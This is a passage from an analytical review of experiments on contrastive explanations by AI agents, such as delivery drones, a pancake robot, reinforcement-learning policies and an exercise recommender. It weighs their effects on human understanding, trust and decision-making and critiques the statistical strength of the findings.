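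Afterwards the volunteers answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 the most favourable. Six of the questions concerned understanding:

| Question | Static filter, normal | Adaptive filter, normal | Adaptive filter, normal and contrastive | Effect of adding contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drones were not too much to follow | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.63 | 0.30 (p = .581) |
| Watching once was enough to understand | 2.87 | 3.47 | 4.00 | 0.53 (p = .177) |
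| The tool helped me understand how it works | 3.13 | 3.87 | 4.33 | 0.47 (p = .168) |
| My understanding of how the tool works | 3.23 | 3.77 | 4.23 | 0.47 (p = .156) |
| The explanation improved my understanding | 2.83 | 3.70 | 4.20 | 0.50 (p = .117) |
| The last sequence had enough detail | 2.57 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 0.03 (p = .993) |

The group with contrastive messages scored significantly higher than the static-filter group on all six questions, but the two groups also had different filters. The gap averaged 1.11 points, and the change of filter alone accounts for 0.73 of it. Contrast added the other 0.38, and its effect was not significant on any question.

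The volunteers also estimated how many problems had occurred. The true number was 12, and the average estimate was 3.3 with the static filter, 6.1 with the adaptive filter and 7.9 with contrast added. Their average estimates of the number of packages, which was 30, were 15.0, 20.1 and 24.1. These estimates are better evidence than the ratings because they have a right answer. However, Mualla and colleagues report no significance test for them. A t-test based on their published averages and errors gives a p-value of about .13 for the effect of contrast on the problem estimates and about .06 for the package estimates, so either effect could be due to chance. People may also have counted problems by noticing each "instead of", without understanding what had gone wrong.

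Trust did not rise, and the three groups gave similar answers about their confidence in the tool, its reliability, its speed and how wary they were of it. The contrast group rated the tool as slightly less predictable than the other two did, by about 0.45 points, though neither difference was significant. That rating may be reasonable, because someone who keeps reading "instead of package 1" learns that the drones often change their plans.

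### Why contrast is not safe everywhere

Mualla and colleagues conclude that agents can use contrastive explanations in all cases "with no fear of overwhelming the human". The experiment doesn't support this conclusion, because its failure to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

With 30 people per group, contrast had to change the rating for "the explanation improved my understanding" by about 0.6 points for the effect to be statistically significant. If the true effect were half a point, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take nearly 80 people per group.

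The experiment also doesn't rule out harm. On the question about following ten drones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of contrast runs from −0.42 to 1.02, so contrast could have made the drones about one point easier to follow or almost half a point harder. To show that contrast was harmless, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable loss and rule out anything larger.

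Nobody in the experiment received contrastive explanations in all cases, either. The drones used normal messages in normal situations, and the adaptive filter turned contrastive messages into normal ones when too many arrived. With ten drones reporting in the last sequence, the two groups with that filter may have read much the same messages, which may be why they rated the detail almost identically. Even the contrast group averaged 2.63 on whether ten drones were manageable, below the neutral point of 3, so people were already finding the simulation hard to follow.

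All six estimates favour contrastive explanations, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people. But the same volunteers answered all six questions, and several questions were very similar, so the agreement among the estimates is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent results would be.

### Contrastive explanations against full ones

Winikoff compared contrastive explanations with full ones and with none at all. Of 161 people who responded online, 30 failed at least one attention check and 27 gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 for the analysis. Each person read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a rescue drone. One group got full explanations, another got contrastive ones and the third got none. At the end, everybody saw both kinds of explanation for every scenario and said which they preferred:

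| What the agent did | Contrastive explanation, in short | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | They were all at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed them by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not at the station yet | Full |
| Gave supplies to a rescuer | It was with the rescuer and held undelivered supplies | No significant preference |
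| Flew towards the supply depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | No significant preference |

Most people would expect a robot to use a mixer, so they are likely to ask why it didn't. Saying that it has no mixer answers that question, which is probably why people liked the short explanation in that scenario.

People may have preferred the full list to the spatula explanation because the explanation's foil, throwing the pancake, was unlikely, or because it left out the fact that the first side was ready. A study could separate these causes by keeping the action and changing the foil to leaving the pancake to cook. The short explanation would then be that the first side was ready. If people preferred this to the full list, the original foil was probably the problem. If they still preferred the list, they may have wanted more detail.

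Stating the foil doesn't make up for choosing it badly. Only two of the six contrastive explanations stated the foil, and one of them explained why the drone was flying to the charging station "instead of charging the battery". People still preferred the full explanation, though unlike an operator, they could not ask again.

The trust results look better for contrastive explanations. On a scale from 1 to 5, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the rescue drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. Both differences were significant, although the one for the drone (p = .042) would not be significant after correcting for two tests. Since all the agents behaved sensibly, more trust was appropriate. The experiment doesn't show whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in an agent that behaved badly.

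However, people who got no explanation trusted the agents about as much as those who got a contrastive one, with medians of 3.33 and 3.5. Contrastive explanations may therefore have avoided a loss of trust that full explanations caused, without increasing trust.

Winikoff also asked people whether the agent had done the right thing. In the first two scenarios, people were more confident that it had when given contrastive explanations than when given full ones. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people given no explanation were more confident than people given full ones. People preferred the full explanation in those same two scenarios, so the explanations people prefer evidently don't always make them more confident in an agent.

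Giving no explanation may have worked so well because the scenario descriptions already contained the deciding facts. For example, participants had already read that the robot had no mixer before they saw this in the explanation. Neither kind of explanation added much new information, and the full one took longer to read. By contrast, the drone operator doesn't know that another drone has delivered package 1 unless they get an explanation.

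Contrastive explanations may be more useful when people have to decide who was responsible. Winikoff describes an experiment on self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, *Towards Accountability* (2021). People given contrastive explanations did not understand the car significantly better than people given plain "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. This makes sense because judging responsibility usually involves asking what else the driver or the car could have done.

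### When people have to remember the baseline

A contrast saves words only if the listener knows what the agent is being compared with. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tests whether relying on that knowledge makes an explanation easier to use. The explanations it tests describe an agent's whole policy (the rule that determines its action in every situation) rather than a single decision.

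A complete description gives the agent's action in every situation. A contrastive one refers to a policy that the reader has memorised, and gives the agent's action only where the two differ:

```
e(S) = π(S)                  if π(S) ≠ π_contrast(S)
e(S) = "same as contrast"    otherwise
```

Here `S` is the situation, `π(S)` is what the agent does in it, and `π_contrast(S)` is what the memorised policy would do.

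The memorised policy belonged to Alice, a player in a maze. She moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, and she stays put if something blocks her way. Suppose another player, Bob, goes right in the first five columns and otherwise moves like Alice. The contrastive description has only two parts, "right in the first five columns" and "same as Alice". The complete description replaces "same as Alice" with the rules for when Bob goes up, goes down or stays put.

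Participants looked at a branching diagram of the policy and predicted the agent's next move. Small diagrams had four or five end points and large ones had nine or ten. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 people who took part because they failed the practice questions. The other 51 used both kinds of description, with one question for each combination of sizes:

| Complete description | Contrastive description | Faster to use | Felt easier | Correct: complete / contrastive |
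|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete | 86% / 80% |
| Small | Large | Complete | Complete | 83% / 72% |
| Large | Large | Complete | No significant difference | 90% / 80% |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference | 84% / 92% |

No difference in accuracy was significant. Contrastive descriptions did not do significantly better than complete ones on any measure, even when the contrastive ones were about half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may have taken extra effort, although 98 per cent of participants could still apply it when tested halfway through. They also think contrastive descriptions might do better when the complete ones are much larger than those in the study.

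These descriptions are contrastive in a weaker sense than the drone's message, because they describe what Bob does differently from Alice but don't explain why. The result still matters for how an agent words a contrast. To understand "Drone 4 is flying its usual route except over the river", the operator has to remember the usual route, whereas "instead of package 1" includes the foil in the message. An operator who has watched the usual route for months would probably recall it more easily than a rule learned a few minutes earlier.

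### Predicting the foil from people's choices

Narayanan and colleagues taught people the baseline. An agent could instead learn what people already expect. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, using a task in which people chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person.

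One of these people was Natalie, who is 62, does little exercise and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates. The system predicted that many people would choose resistance training, so it explained that although resistance training may build more muscle, pilates is better for flexibility.

The system scores each exercise by how well it suits the person:

```
score = w · g(person, exercise)
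```

The function `g` lists how well the exercise matches the person's fitness, goals and preferences, and the weights `w` determine how much each match counts. The researchers calculated one set of weights from an exercise expert's choices and another from ordinary people's choices. When the AI is right, it recommends the exercise that scores highest under the expert's weights. The foil is the exercise, other than the AI's recommendation, that scores highest under ordinary people's weights.

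To find the reasons, the system goes back to the expert's weights and compares the two exercises item by item. With invented numbers, Natalie's case might look like this:

| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building muscle | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Can be done indoors | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Positive differences support the AI's choice, and negative ones support the foil. The indoor setting is left out because it applies to both. GPT-4 then turned the remaining items into sentences.

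Buçinca and colleagues analysed the results of 628 people. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 more with or without help from the AI, and finally another five alone. The last five measured whether people had learned anything. The AI was simulated to be right about 71 per cent of the time. The comparison group received what the researchers call unilateral explanations, which listed the reasons for the AI's choice without mentioning an alternative, much like a full explanation. The results, with the final scores adjusted for how well people did at the start, were:

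| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | Does not apply |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own earlier choice | 43% | 59% |

People who had seen predicted foils later did significantly better by themselves than those who had seen unilateral explanations (p = .02). The gain was a modest 8 percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. Contrast didn't significantly reduce accuracy while people had the AI's help. They were right 56 per cent of the time with predicted foils and 58 per cent with unilateral explanations.

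Predicted foils did better than random ones, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suited the person in some way, so it was often a sensible foil. In medicine, a random treatment might be so obviously wrong that comparing it with the right one would waste a doctor's time.

Explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with people's own choices did not work better than those that used predicted choices. People in the own-choice group had to choose first, and the AI then explained why its choice was better. They felt less competent and less free to decide than people who saw a predicted foil from the start. They also saw fewer contrasts, because they received a unilateral explanation when their choice matched the AI's.

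How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they learned. This is a reason for caution about the drone experiment, which relied mostly on people's ratings of their own understanding.

Contrastive explanations did not help people reject bad advice, but the study's design made this unlikely. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the most likely human mistake, and the foil was the next most likely one. People were therefore comparing two wrong answers, with an explanation that favoured the AI's. A contrast with the right answer might have exposed the error.

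Drone designers could use this method by having operators watch recorded flights, pause before each turn and predict where the drone will go next. A model trained on their answers could then supply the foil during real flights. The model could also test whether the drone's behaviour is abnormal, because a drone that does what the model predicts needs only a normal message. Buçinca and colleagues' system, by contrast, always chooses a foil that differs from the AI's recommendation, even if most people would agree with the AI, and presents the foil as what "many people" would choose. An operator who already expected the drone to go to package 2 would find such a contrast confusing.

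### Telling good advice from bad

There is some evidence that contrast can help people spot a machine's mistakes. Gentile, in *Publications*, summarises two experiments, each with 24 participants who used a machine-learning aid to maintain a hydraulic system.

The first, published in 2023, combined contrastive explanations with what Gentile calls normative ones. The summary doesn't define "normative", which shouldn't be confused with "normal". In other work on explainable AI, a normative explanation shows what is typical of the category a model has chosen, such as the usual sensor readings for a worn valve. With normative explanations, people decided faster and found the work less demanding. Adding contrastive explanations also helped them tell the aid's correct estimates from its incorrect ones.

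If "normative" has its usual meaning here, the combination makes sense. Readings typical of a worn valve may be just as typical of a leaking pump, and only comparing the two would show that the aid had little reason to choose the valve.

The second experiment, published in 2025, added counterfactual explanations to the other two. This reduced false alarms and may also have reduced decision time and workload, though Gentile advises caution about those last two benefits. Each experiment had only 24 people, so the same caution seems sensible for all of these results. The results also concern contrast added to another explanation, so they don't show how well it would work by itself.

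### Which experiments test the rule

Few of these experiments bear directly on Mualla and colleagues' rule for when to use contrast:

| Experiment | Contrast compared with | Source of the foil | Was the situation abnormal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mualla and colleagues | Normal messages | The drone's old plan or the assistant's beliefs | Sometimes, but people rated the whole simulation |
| Winikoff | Full explanations and none | The agent's goal-plan tree | Mostly not |
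| Omeiza and colleagues | Plain "why" explanations | Not given in Winikoff's account | Yes, at least for the collision or near miss |
| Narayanan and colleagues | Complete descriptions | A policy people had just learned | Bob departed from Alice's policy in half the cases |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Unilateral explanations and no AI | Other people's choices, a random choice or the person's own | Only if the AI's choice surprised the person |

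The drone experiment comes closest to testing the rule, because one group received messages that followed it and another received only normal messages through the same filter. Comparing these groups can show whether the rule is better than never using contrast. No group received contrastive messages in normal situations, so the experiment can't show whether the rule is better than always using contrast. It also can't show whether contrast helped specifically when something went wrong, because people gave one set of ratings for everything they had seen.

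Riveiro and Thill (2022) examined the other part of the rule, whether people want a different explanation when a system does something unexpected. In scenarios with a program that classifies texts, people preferred factual explanations when the output matched expectations and mechanistic ones, which concern how the system works, when it didn't. Their preferences also depended on whether they chose from a list or answered in their own words.

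This supports changing the explanation after a surprise, but not making the new explanation contrastive. After an unexpected turn, the drone's operator might want to know how the drones divide up the packages, which "instead of package 1" doesn't explain.

A direct test would use both kinds of message in both kinds of situation. Some operators would see drone 1 abandon package 1, and others would see it fly to package 2 as planned. Half of each group would read a normal message and half a contrastive one, and everybody would then say whether package 1 still needed collecting. If the rule is right, contrastive messages should improve answers when the plan has changed, and slow people down or mislead them when it hasn't. If they help in the first case and do no harm in the second, the drones could always use them and would not need to detect abnormal situations.
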